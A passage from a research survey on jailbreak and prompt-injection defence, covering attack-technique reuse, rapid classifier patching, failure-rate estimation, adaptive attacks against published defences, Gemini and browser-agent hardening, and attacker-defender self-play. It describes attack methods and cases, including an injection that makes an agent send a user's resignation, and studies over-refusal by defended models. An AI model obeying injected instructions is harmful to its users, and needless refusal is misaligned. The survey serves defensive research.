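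If new attacks mostly recombine old techniques, a defender could prepare for attacks that nobody has written yet. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) tested this idea on 32 attack papers published over two years. An automated pipeline extracted the techniques, which the paper calls skills, and compressed them into a smaller dictionary. The test was whether a few entries from earlier attacks could reconstruct the skills in later ones. If v is a vector representing a new skill and the d_j are the dictionary entries, the aim is to find

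$$v \approx \sum_j c_j d_j$$

with most of the coefficients c_j equal to zero. Earlier skills explained later attacks well, and the fit improved as the dictionary covered more skills. The paper also trained models on varied combinations of skills, which made them more resistant to unseen attacks. Covering more skills helped in a way that simply adding more data did not.

The training result is better evidence than the reconstruction because it depends on how models respond to attacks, while the reconstruction depends on how a language model describes them. Two attacks with similar descriptions can differ in the details that make one of them work. Researchers also read one another's papers, so published attacks may overlap more than attacks from a model trained only by reward.

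A possible counterexample comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning found strategies that were absent from the company's human red-teaming and from outside reports. OpenAI did not publish an analysis of the strategies' parts, so they could still be new combinations of old techniques.

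PIAtlas also supports the idea, but at a much coarser level. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. All 779 categories that described how an attack is constructed fitted into the six classes, and each of 13 publicly disclosed incidents could be described with three classes or fewer. But classes this broad would fit almost any attack, and a defence that stops the known attacks in a class may not stop a new one.

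How often attackers use each technique can also change, even if the techniques don't. In a contest where people attacking a simulated email assistant could adapt to its defences, 69% of the sampled attack templates used obfuscation, compared with 5% in standard benchmarks, and 76% faked the source, compared with 35%. A developer who tests only on the benchmarks would see both techniques much less often than these attackers used them.

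### Turning a few examples into a patch

A developer who has seen one successful attack can generate many more like it and train a defence on them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls this jailbreak proliferation. It differs from automated red-teaming because the generator imitates a known attack instead of looking for a new one.

The researchers tested five defences against six published jailbreak strategies, using between one and a few successful examples of each strategy. For each strategy, a language model summarized the approach and then wrote 1,000 attempts in the same style for other harmful requests. The defences included automatically written text filters and extra instructions added to the user's prompt. A fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, used as an input classifier, performed best.

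Given one example of each strategy, this classifier cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For variants of the strategies that it hadn't seen, such as one that switched to a different code, the factor was more than 15. Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to refuse about as many harmless prompts as before, so the gain did not come from refusing more prompts of every kind.

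When the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With 1,000 generated attempts per strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the attempts also helped, though less consistently.

Later systems have automated more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts unlike its training data and updates itself on them. It reached its best detection rate after 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of 2. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor uses in production. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. The system then generates about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, checks them, and retrains the classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours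 of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

The harmless samples are there to stop the classifier from blocking an entire style or subject. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of role-play attacks but also blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts. After an update for these attacks, it caught about 98% of them and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless prompts.

Sangfor's results also show how broadly each patch works. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The rows list new threats in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

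| Threat | Original classifier | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Disguise in mathematical notation | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Each update worked well against its own threat and against published attacks of the same kind that Sangfor had not used in training. But updates for earlier threats raised scores on later ones by only 3 to 11 points. After five updates, the classifier was still fairly weak against mathematical disguises until it was trained on examples of them. If new attacks are mostly recombinations of old ones, a classifier apparently must be trained on far more of the old ones to benefit.

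Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats on its own. Staff had to take over for the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the samples are weak in such languages. AdaptiveGuard did poorly on the territorial misinformation, scoring 19, because those prompts looked like ordinary traffic and never triggered an update.

Developers have also used quick patches on frontier models. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), within about two weeks the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. After OpenAI's own trained attacker discovered a new class of prompt injections against the browser agent in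 ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after these changes.

Developers can patch an attack seen in use only after somebody has noticed it. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify a successful jailbreak soon after it happens, and say that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer could cause great damage. They did not test attackers who know how the patches are made and design attacks to evade them.

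### Estimating how often the target will fail

Failed attacks are informative too. If each independent prompt from an attacker succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a target resists all 3,000 of an attacker's prompts, its failure rate against that attacker is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 1,000 successes in a million attempts.

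The samples have to be independent. If the 3,000 attempts are really 300 prompts tried ten times each, the upper limit on the true success rate could be closer to 1%, because a prompt that fails once will often fail again. If the judge misses 47% of real jailbreaks, as Llama Guard did in Chao and colleagues' comparison, zero recorded successes in 3,000 attempts would put the limit at about 0.19%.

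The larger problem is that the bound doesn't cover attacks the attacker never proposes. If all 3,000 attempts are blocked, the bound is 0.1% whether the attacker repeated one tactic or tried hundreds.

The bound also doesn't give the failure rate for ordinary users, who write different prompts. Importance weighting can in principle convert one rate into the other. Let f(s) be the chance that the target fails on prompt s, and let q and r again be the distributions of the attacker's prompts and of ordinary traffic. The failure rate on ordinary traffic is

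$$F = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim r}\big[f(s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[\frac{r(s)}{q(s)}\,f(s)\right], \qquad \hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,J(s_i),$$

where the s_i are prompts from the attacker and J is 1 when the judge records a failure. The weight r/q corrects for how much more often the attacker writes a prompt than ordinary users do. Suppose that half of an attacker's prompts are of one kind, which succeeds 40% of the time, and the rest always fail. Its success rate is 20%. If only one ordinary prompt in a million is of that kind, those prompts cause 0.4 failures per million in ordinary use.

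The formula is valid only under a support condition. The attacker must have some chance of writing every prompt that ordinary users might write and on which the target might fail:

$$q(s) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad r(s)\,f(s) > 0.$$

If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 is of a second kind, on which the target fails 10% of the time, that kind adds ten failures per million prompts, 25 times as many as the first kind. If the attacker never writes such prompts, the estimate omits these failures, however many samples the developer takes.

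A language model usually gives every possible prompt at least a tiny probability, so the condition may technically hold without helping much. If the attacker writes the second kind of prompt once in ten million attempts, 3,000 samples will almost certainly contain none. If one appears and succeeds, its weight is 1,000, and the estimated failure rate jumps to 33%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when sampling produces many failures.

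Another obstacle is that nobody knows r(s) exactly. A developer could estimate it by fitting a language model to past traffic, or could estimate the ratio r/q with a detector, since r/q equals (1 − D)/D for the ideal detector described earlier. But a real detector is least accurate on prompts that were rare in its training data, and those may be the prompts with the largest weights.

Most recent work avoids this difficulty by fixing the prompt and estimating how often the target's random replies to it will be harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made an unsafe version of each target by altering its internal activations, then sampled replies from it and reweighted them. The probabilities needed for reweighting are available because both versions are language models. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling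 but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They mixed the unsafe version with the original target to guard against under-coverage. A developer weighting prompts could similarly take a share α of them from ordinary traffic, which keeps every weight below 1/α.

Such estimates matter because a model that refuses a request on the first try may still answer it on a later one. Llama-3.1-8B was given 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. When it always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. But rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to traffic as a whole.

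Other methods need no unsafe version of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model and put more of the budget into partly written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with introducing importance sampling over a language model's inputs. Their work was limited to predicting a single output token on artificial prompts.

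### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how a model will behave at that larger scale. The method measures each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, even if none appeared in testing, and then examines how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

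If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, their method assumes that, for large n,

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx c + d\,\log n,$$

and fits the constants c and d to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in n then divides −log Q by the same amount. For example, suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The forecast is 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

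For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote prompts to get information about 19 dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and some were much further off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

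The forecasts can also help a developer choose an attacker. The method predicted whether a cheap model or an expensive one would find the riskier prompt on a fixed budget. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79% of the time.

These forecasts rely on later prompts coming from the same distribution as the tested ones, so they apply to more prompts from the same attacker but not to a different attacker. Jones and colleagues did not test people who adapt to the model, and their largest simulated deployments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test.

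### Attributing a prompt to a generator

There is little evidence on whether a defender can tell which attacker model wrote a given prompt. In this field, "attribution" usually means something other than identifying a prompt's author. In *PIShield* (2025), attribution-based defences look for the part of a prompt that caused the model to misbehave.

In principle, a defender with copies of all the likely generators could compare how probable the prompt is under each. If generator g produces a share w_g of all prompts, then

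$$P(g \mid s) = \frac{w_g\, q_g(s)}{\sum_h w_h\, q_h(s)}.$$

The sum has to cover every possible source, including people and generators the defender has never seen. If the true source is missing, the formula will still attribute the output to one of the others, possibly with high confidence.

Attack prompts may carry recognizable traces of their source. The PIAtlas clusters partly followed each benchmark's wording, and a trained attacker that has settled on a few tactics might be just as easy to recognize. *Guarding the Guardrails* labelled some contest entries as automatic attacks, but these relied on strings that earlier studies had published, and recognizing a known string is much easier than identifying the generator of a new one. Sources could also be hard to tell apart because several attackers share a base model or training data, and anyone can have another language model reword a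 prompt. A convincing test of a classifier that identifies sources would need to include reworded prompts and generators the classifier had never seen.

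## Fixed defences against attackers trained to beat them

Developers often test a defence on existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and then write new attacks. Researchers call a test that allows for this an adaptive evaluation. Defences that looked almost perfect on existing attacks have mostly done badly in adaptive evaluations.

### Why stored attacks give a flattering result

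Suppose there are two ways to attack a model, and a defence can block only one of them. If the developer chooses the defence after seeing the attack, every attack fails. If the attacker chooses the attack after seeing the defence, every attack succeeds. More generally, if f(D,s) is the chance that attack s succeeds against defence D, then

$$\max_{s}\,\min_{D}\, f(D,s) \;\leq\; \min_{D}\,\max_{s}\, f(D,s).$$

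The developer moves last on the left-hand side and the attacker on the right. A test on stored attacks resembles the left-hand side, because the developer usually knew those attacks, or similar ones, while designing the defence. Once the defence is in use, the attacker moves last, as on the right-hand side.

A filter that memorized 1,000 stored attacks and blocked nothing else would get a perfect score on them and give no other protection. Real defences generalize better than that, but testing them on stored attacks can't measure how much better. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that attacks learned by reinforcement learning will be unfamiliar to any defence trained on a fixed set of attacks.

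### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add protective text to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, use a separate detector, or run a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

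The team used four methods: GCG, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, an attacker trained with GRPO, and a contest with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

The table shows the evolutionary search's results against Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent comes across injected instructions while using tools such as email. The stored attack is a fixed text that comes with the benchmark. The search was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median covers only the scenarios in which it succeeded.

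| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Stored attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
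| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The stored attack never succeeded against MELON or PIGuard. The search also succeeded least often against PIGuard, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. On GPT-5 Mini, another model, the stored attack never worked even without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A score of zero on the stored attack therefore does not show whether a defence helps.

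Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% with full details.

The trained attacker was tested against four of the defences. On HarmBench, it succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers, which had almost completely stopped AmpleGCG-Plus. This attacker trained against the defended model, while AmpleGCG-Plus had learned from attacks on an undefended one. The underlying models may also have differed.

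These experiments can't show whether training works better than search. The other eight defences faced only the evolutionary search and people. The trained attacker and GCG both attacked one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, and did about equally well, with success rates of 98% and 96%.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of the search per scenario, and the search's results varied a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

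Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text can't change such a plan, so the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the study's scenarios. The researchers note that this design suits only some tasks. Still, their results mainly concern defences that rely on a model to recognize or resist an attack.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar divide. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models with nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary application code held. It checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secret got past it in 15,000 attacks. However, code can presumably recognize a known secret more easily than it can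 recognize harmful advice.

### How Google hardened Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a cycle of finding attacks, training on them and testing again. In the tests, an agent has private information, such as a passport number, in its conversation and reads an email or calendar entry that the attacker has written. The attack succeeds if the agent passes on the information through a tool. The attacker doesn't know the information or the conversation, so a single injected text has to work in many conversations.

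Google first ran three automated searches against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. In every setting, at least one search succeeded more than 70% of the time. The team then tried eight add-on defences and compared attacks developed with and without each defence in place. In 16 of the 24 pairings of attack and defence, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as those developed against the undefended one. They did worse in the other eight, and Google suspects this is because some defended models gave the search a poor signal even though they were still vulnerable.

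Google used a language model to turn the successful attacks into many thousands of new ones. It paired them with safe responses, in which the agent ignores the injection and does what the user asked. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 using fine-tuning on these pairs and reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks that misuse the email tool but none that misuse the calendar tool.

The success rate of 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often than 18% of the time.

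| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (one model writes, another suggests improvements) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds unreadable text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, but TAP was almost as successful as before in the calendar scenario. It found its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 after 2,160 queries, half as many as on Gemini 2.0.

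Adding a warning to the prompt cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that protection seems to come from the warning rather than the new training, since TAP succeeded only 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, which had the warning but not the training. But Google thinks the warning may be overfitted to these simple scenarios, and it could interfere when a user really wants to share private information.

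Google measured all these success rates, but its broader claims have less support. Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in more than its safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that training. Google bases its claim that the training did no harm to general ability on a leaderboard score level with those of other top models, not on a comparison with the same model trained without the attacks. It also concedes that nobody can quantify the protection against other kinds of attack, because training and testing used the same three searches, none of which involved training an attacker model.

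Later Gemini models resist attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had teams of prompted agents attack seven models, with up to 320 queries per scenario. The attackers tried to make each model take a harmless action that its user hadn't asked for. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon itself in 66%. The Gemini models ran without their external defences, so the finished products' rates may differ.

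### How OpenAI hardened Atlas

OpenAI's December 2025 account of its Atlas browser agent describes a similar cycle, but with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker, a frontier language model, drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the browser agent would produce. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before submitting it. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to have an advantage over them.

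OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks, giving priority to those that still work. It released one such version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to find weaknesses outside the model and improve safeguards there, such as monitoring or the safety instructions the model receives. It says it can apply the same process to techniques from real attacks.

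The account demonstrates one attack, in which the user asks for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive, so the attacker found at least one serious weakness. OpenAI also says that the new agent is more robust and that the cycle will make attacks increasingly costly. These are only assertions, because OpenAI gives no success rates or query budgets and does not compare the agent before and after training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) does give measurements for a later attacker that trained jointly with its defenders.

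### The case for fixed defences

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The difficulty also matters to a company running a service, because a defence that only slows attackers down may be enough to make most of them give up, or to get them caught.

In the AgentDojo table, the median number of queries rises from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard. If each failed attempt had a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, the attacker would reach a 13th attempt 54% of the time, but a 46th only 10% of the time. A detector that an attacker can eventually beat may therefore still be useful if somebody is watching for failed attempts.

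This argument is weaker if the attacker can practise where the defender can't see. Someone planning a prompt injection can develop it on a similar open model, or spread the attempts over several accounts, and then send the victim only the finished text. The argument also has little direct evidence behind it, since neither Nasr and colleagues nor Google included account closures or rate limits in their tests.

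The evidence on how much money and effort attacks take is patchy. Google's attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 each to develop, but Google gives no such figure for Gemini 2.5. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says its testers needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse on one model as on another released six months earlier. This is probably the same rise Davies described. Attacks in Anthropic's Anvil experiments also took more messages with the safeguards turned on.

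Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. One universal jailbreak led the company to redesign the safeguards instead of just patching that attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

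Anthropic doesn't say how long any of this took. The testers had internal documentation, live classifier scores and versions of the models without safeguards, so an ordinary attacker would presumably need longer than they did.

### What a sound test needs

The attacker should train on the defence that will be deployed, including any filters around the model. In *CoER* (2026), training raised an attacker's success rate against one frozen defender from 39% to 50% after supervised fine-tuning and 66% after reinforcement learning. The attacker's general ability matters too. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, but Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios when attacking itself, so a developer who tested with only the weaker models would have found no successful attacks.

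*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each version of a target, with and without the defence, and gives each attacker eight attempts at 108 examples held out from training. Without the undefended version as a baseline, a low success rate against the defended version might only mean that the attacker was weak.

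Training can also fail because the defence blocks nearly everything at first. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary GRPO did poorly against strong defences because the attacker stopped exploring before it found anything that worked. After they changed the training so that the attacker kept exploring and learned more from rare successes, the defences proved vulnerable. Testers should therefore also try attacks developed on the undefended model, which did better in eight of Google's 24 pairings.

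A resistance rate means little without the number of queries the attacker was allowed. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the strongest attacker in 31% of scenarios after 150 queries but only 6% after 320. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports results at four budgets, from 5 to 40 queries, so readers can see how quickly a defence fails. Evaluations that use a trained attacker should also report the number of queries used in training, since the attacker may need very few afterwards.

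Testers should also say whether the attacker can reuse what it learns. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacking agents add successful strategies to a shared collection during the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance within 150 queries fell from 35% to 5%, even though the attacker's weights never changed.

The judge that scores the final results should be one that the attacker didn't train on, because the attacker may have learned to exploit the judge that rewarded it. *Diagnose Before You Refine* uses one judge during the attack and two others to score the results. But an independent judge can still be wrong. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of judging jailbreaks on the same data and found large differences. HarmBench's method was right about 80% of the time overall, but only 53% of the attacks it counted as successes were real successes. Because judges can make such mistakes, Nasr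 and colleagues checked their attacks by hand. Prompt injections are often easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

Even a test that meets all these conditions can't prove that a defence is secure. Others may also be unable to repeat the test on the next model, because most researchers don't release their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse, as Kurakin and colleagues note. Developers could get around this by giving outside testers the kind of access that Anthropic gave the two government bodies.

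## Training attackers and defenders against each other

Google and OpenAI hardened Gemini and Atlas by repeatedly finding attacks and then training on them. Self-play instead trains the attacker and the defender at the same time, each against the other's current behaviour. Once the defender resists a tactic, the attacker has to find another, which gives the defender something new to learn from.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

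As before, let q be an attacker with weights θ, and let the defender p now have trainable weights φ. If R(x,y) is the judge's score for the harm in reply y to request x, the simplest version of the game is

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\;y\sim p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,s)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

The attacker changes θ to increase the expected harm, and the defender changes φ to reduce it. This is a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

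A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the expected harm at an equilibrium is v, no strategy available to the attacker can cause more expected harm than v against that defender, because otherwise the attacker would gain by switching to it. This limit also applies to attacks that nobody has tried, which a test on stored attacks can't cover.

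Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, derive a safety guarantee that holds at equilibrium. They score replies from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), and a plain refusal gets 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender could always score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If the reply to some prompt scored below this average, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, which can't happen at equilibrium. Every reply must therefore score at least 0, which Liu and colleagues count as safe.

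The guarantee doesn't cover harm that the judge misses. If the defender's replies vary, it covers only their average score, so a few could be harmful even if the average is good. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can use any prompt, but a drift penalty keeps a real attacker close to ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

### Why training may cycle

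Take the earlier case of two tactics, of which the defender can block only one at a time. If the attacker uses the first tactic with probability a and the defender blocks it with probability d, the success rate is a(1−d) + (1−a)d. At equilibrium both probabilities are one half, and half of all attacks succeed. But if each side follows its own gradient, they change over time as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1-2d, \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = 2a-1.$$

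When the defender mostly blocks the first tactic, the attacker moves to the second. The defender then shifts to blocking the second, which makes the first effective again, and the two circle the equilibrium without reaching it. With fixed-size updates, as in real training, they move further away from it.

A drift penalty damps this cycling and can make the models converge, although where they converge then depends on the starting models. Averaging a model's weights over recent updates or training it against several opponents at once can also reduce the cycling.

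A language model may be able to learn to block both tactics, so training need not cycle between them. But the model may forget how to resist the first while learning to resist the second. A developer can check for this by testing early attackers against late defenders, and late attackers against early defenders.

### Why the defender needs a reward for helping

The theorem doesn't rule out a defender that refuses everything, which would be safe but useless. If refusal is the best possible reply to some harmful request, an attacker that always makes this request and a defender that always refuses are in equilibrium.

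Liu and colleagues tested a defence called LLM-LAT on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it almost eliminated harmful answers. But on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, the share of requests the model answered fell from 92% to 0.4%.

Developers include harmless requests in the training. In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker rewrites them to look suspicious. If the defender refuses one, it loses reward and the attacker gains some. The attacker also earns reward for rewrites that don't change whether a request is harmful, so the defender can't assume that every prompt is an attack.

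### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam trains a single model as both attacker and defender, and an instruction sets its role. In each role the model reasons before it writes, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role. Because the two roles receive nearly opposite rewards, the algorithm normalizes their scores separately, which Liu and colleagues found critical for learning both roles.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B. The WildJailbreak and DAN figures are the share of stored jailbreaks from each set that succeeded. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

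| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74% | 22% | 37% |
| Defender only, on fixed attacks | 51% | 12% | 23% |
| Self-play | 27% | 4% | 21% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary conversations | 51% | 10% | 36% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversations | 37% | 11% | 38% |

Self-play alone produced the safest model, but its ordinary answers got much worse, even though it was rewarded for not refusing harmless requests. Adding supervised training on ordinary conversations restored the quality of those answers but made the model somewhat less safe. With this addition, self-play still did better on WildJailbreak than training against fixed attacks, but no better on DAN. The starting requests for training came from WildJailbreak, so DAN may be the better test of unfamiliar attacks.

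Self-play had a clearer effect on the attacker, whose attacks became more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. In Active Attacks, repairing the target also kept the attacks varied. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone, but needed no extra memory because it still used only one model.

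### The case for separate models

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to sharing weights between attacker and defender and to making the game zero-sum. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models whose objectives conflict but are not exact opposites.

They object to a zero-sum game because of gibberish. C measures how fully a reply complies with a request, and D measures how well it deflects the request by offering safe, related information. The possible rewards are as follows.

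| Request | Defender | Attacker in a zero-sum game | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | D | −D | C |
| Harmless | C | −C | D |

A gibberish reply neither complies nor deflects, so both C and D are zero. In the zero-sum game, that is the best result the attacker can get, so the attacker may learn to confuse the defender instead of jailbreaking it. AdvGame gives the attacker no reward for such a reply. The objection applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam, where the attacker gets the reward for harm only if a classifier labels the reply harmful.

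AdvGame's judge compares two replies and picks the better one instead of scoring each. Paulus and colleagues consider this method more reliable and harder to exploit. The models that generate the training examples use weights averaged over recent updates.

Paulus and colleagues compared these choices on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are the shares of stored jailbreaks that succeeded.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
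|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores each reply alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

AdvGame did far better than Self-RedTeam, but the table doesn't show that separate weights were the reason. AdvGame's GRPO version is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate weights and new objectives, and it was only slightly safer on HarmBench and DAN. Most of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from comparing replies in pairs and averaging the weights. Training the attacker mattered less than either of those, although it halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak.

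The gains also extended to new attacks, at least readable ones. PAIR succeeded on 45% of requests to the original model, 37% of those to Self-RedTeam and 7% of those to AdvGame. GCG, which writes gibberish, succeeded about equally often against the two defences, at 23% and 25%. On Llama-3.1-8B, both defences refused too many harmless requests. The original model answered 99% of those in WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam 73% and AdvGame 70%. Liu and colleagues report 94% for their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam. The 73% is for a version that Paulus and colleagues had to train from the published method, and they used a different judge.

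Paulus and colleagues argue against sharing weights between the attacker and the defender. They say that sharing entangles the two objectives and may lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks, and that a model which can write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Self-RedTeam's results show that such a model can still learn to refuse harmful requests more often. But anyone who receives the model may also receive a usable attacker, which is a good practical reason for a developer to keep the two separate. Neither team compared shared and separate weights with everything else held equal, so the effect of sharing on training remains unclear.

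### Taking turns

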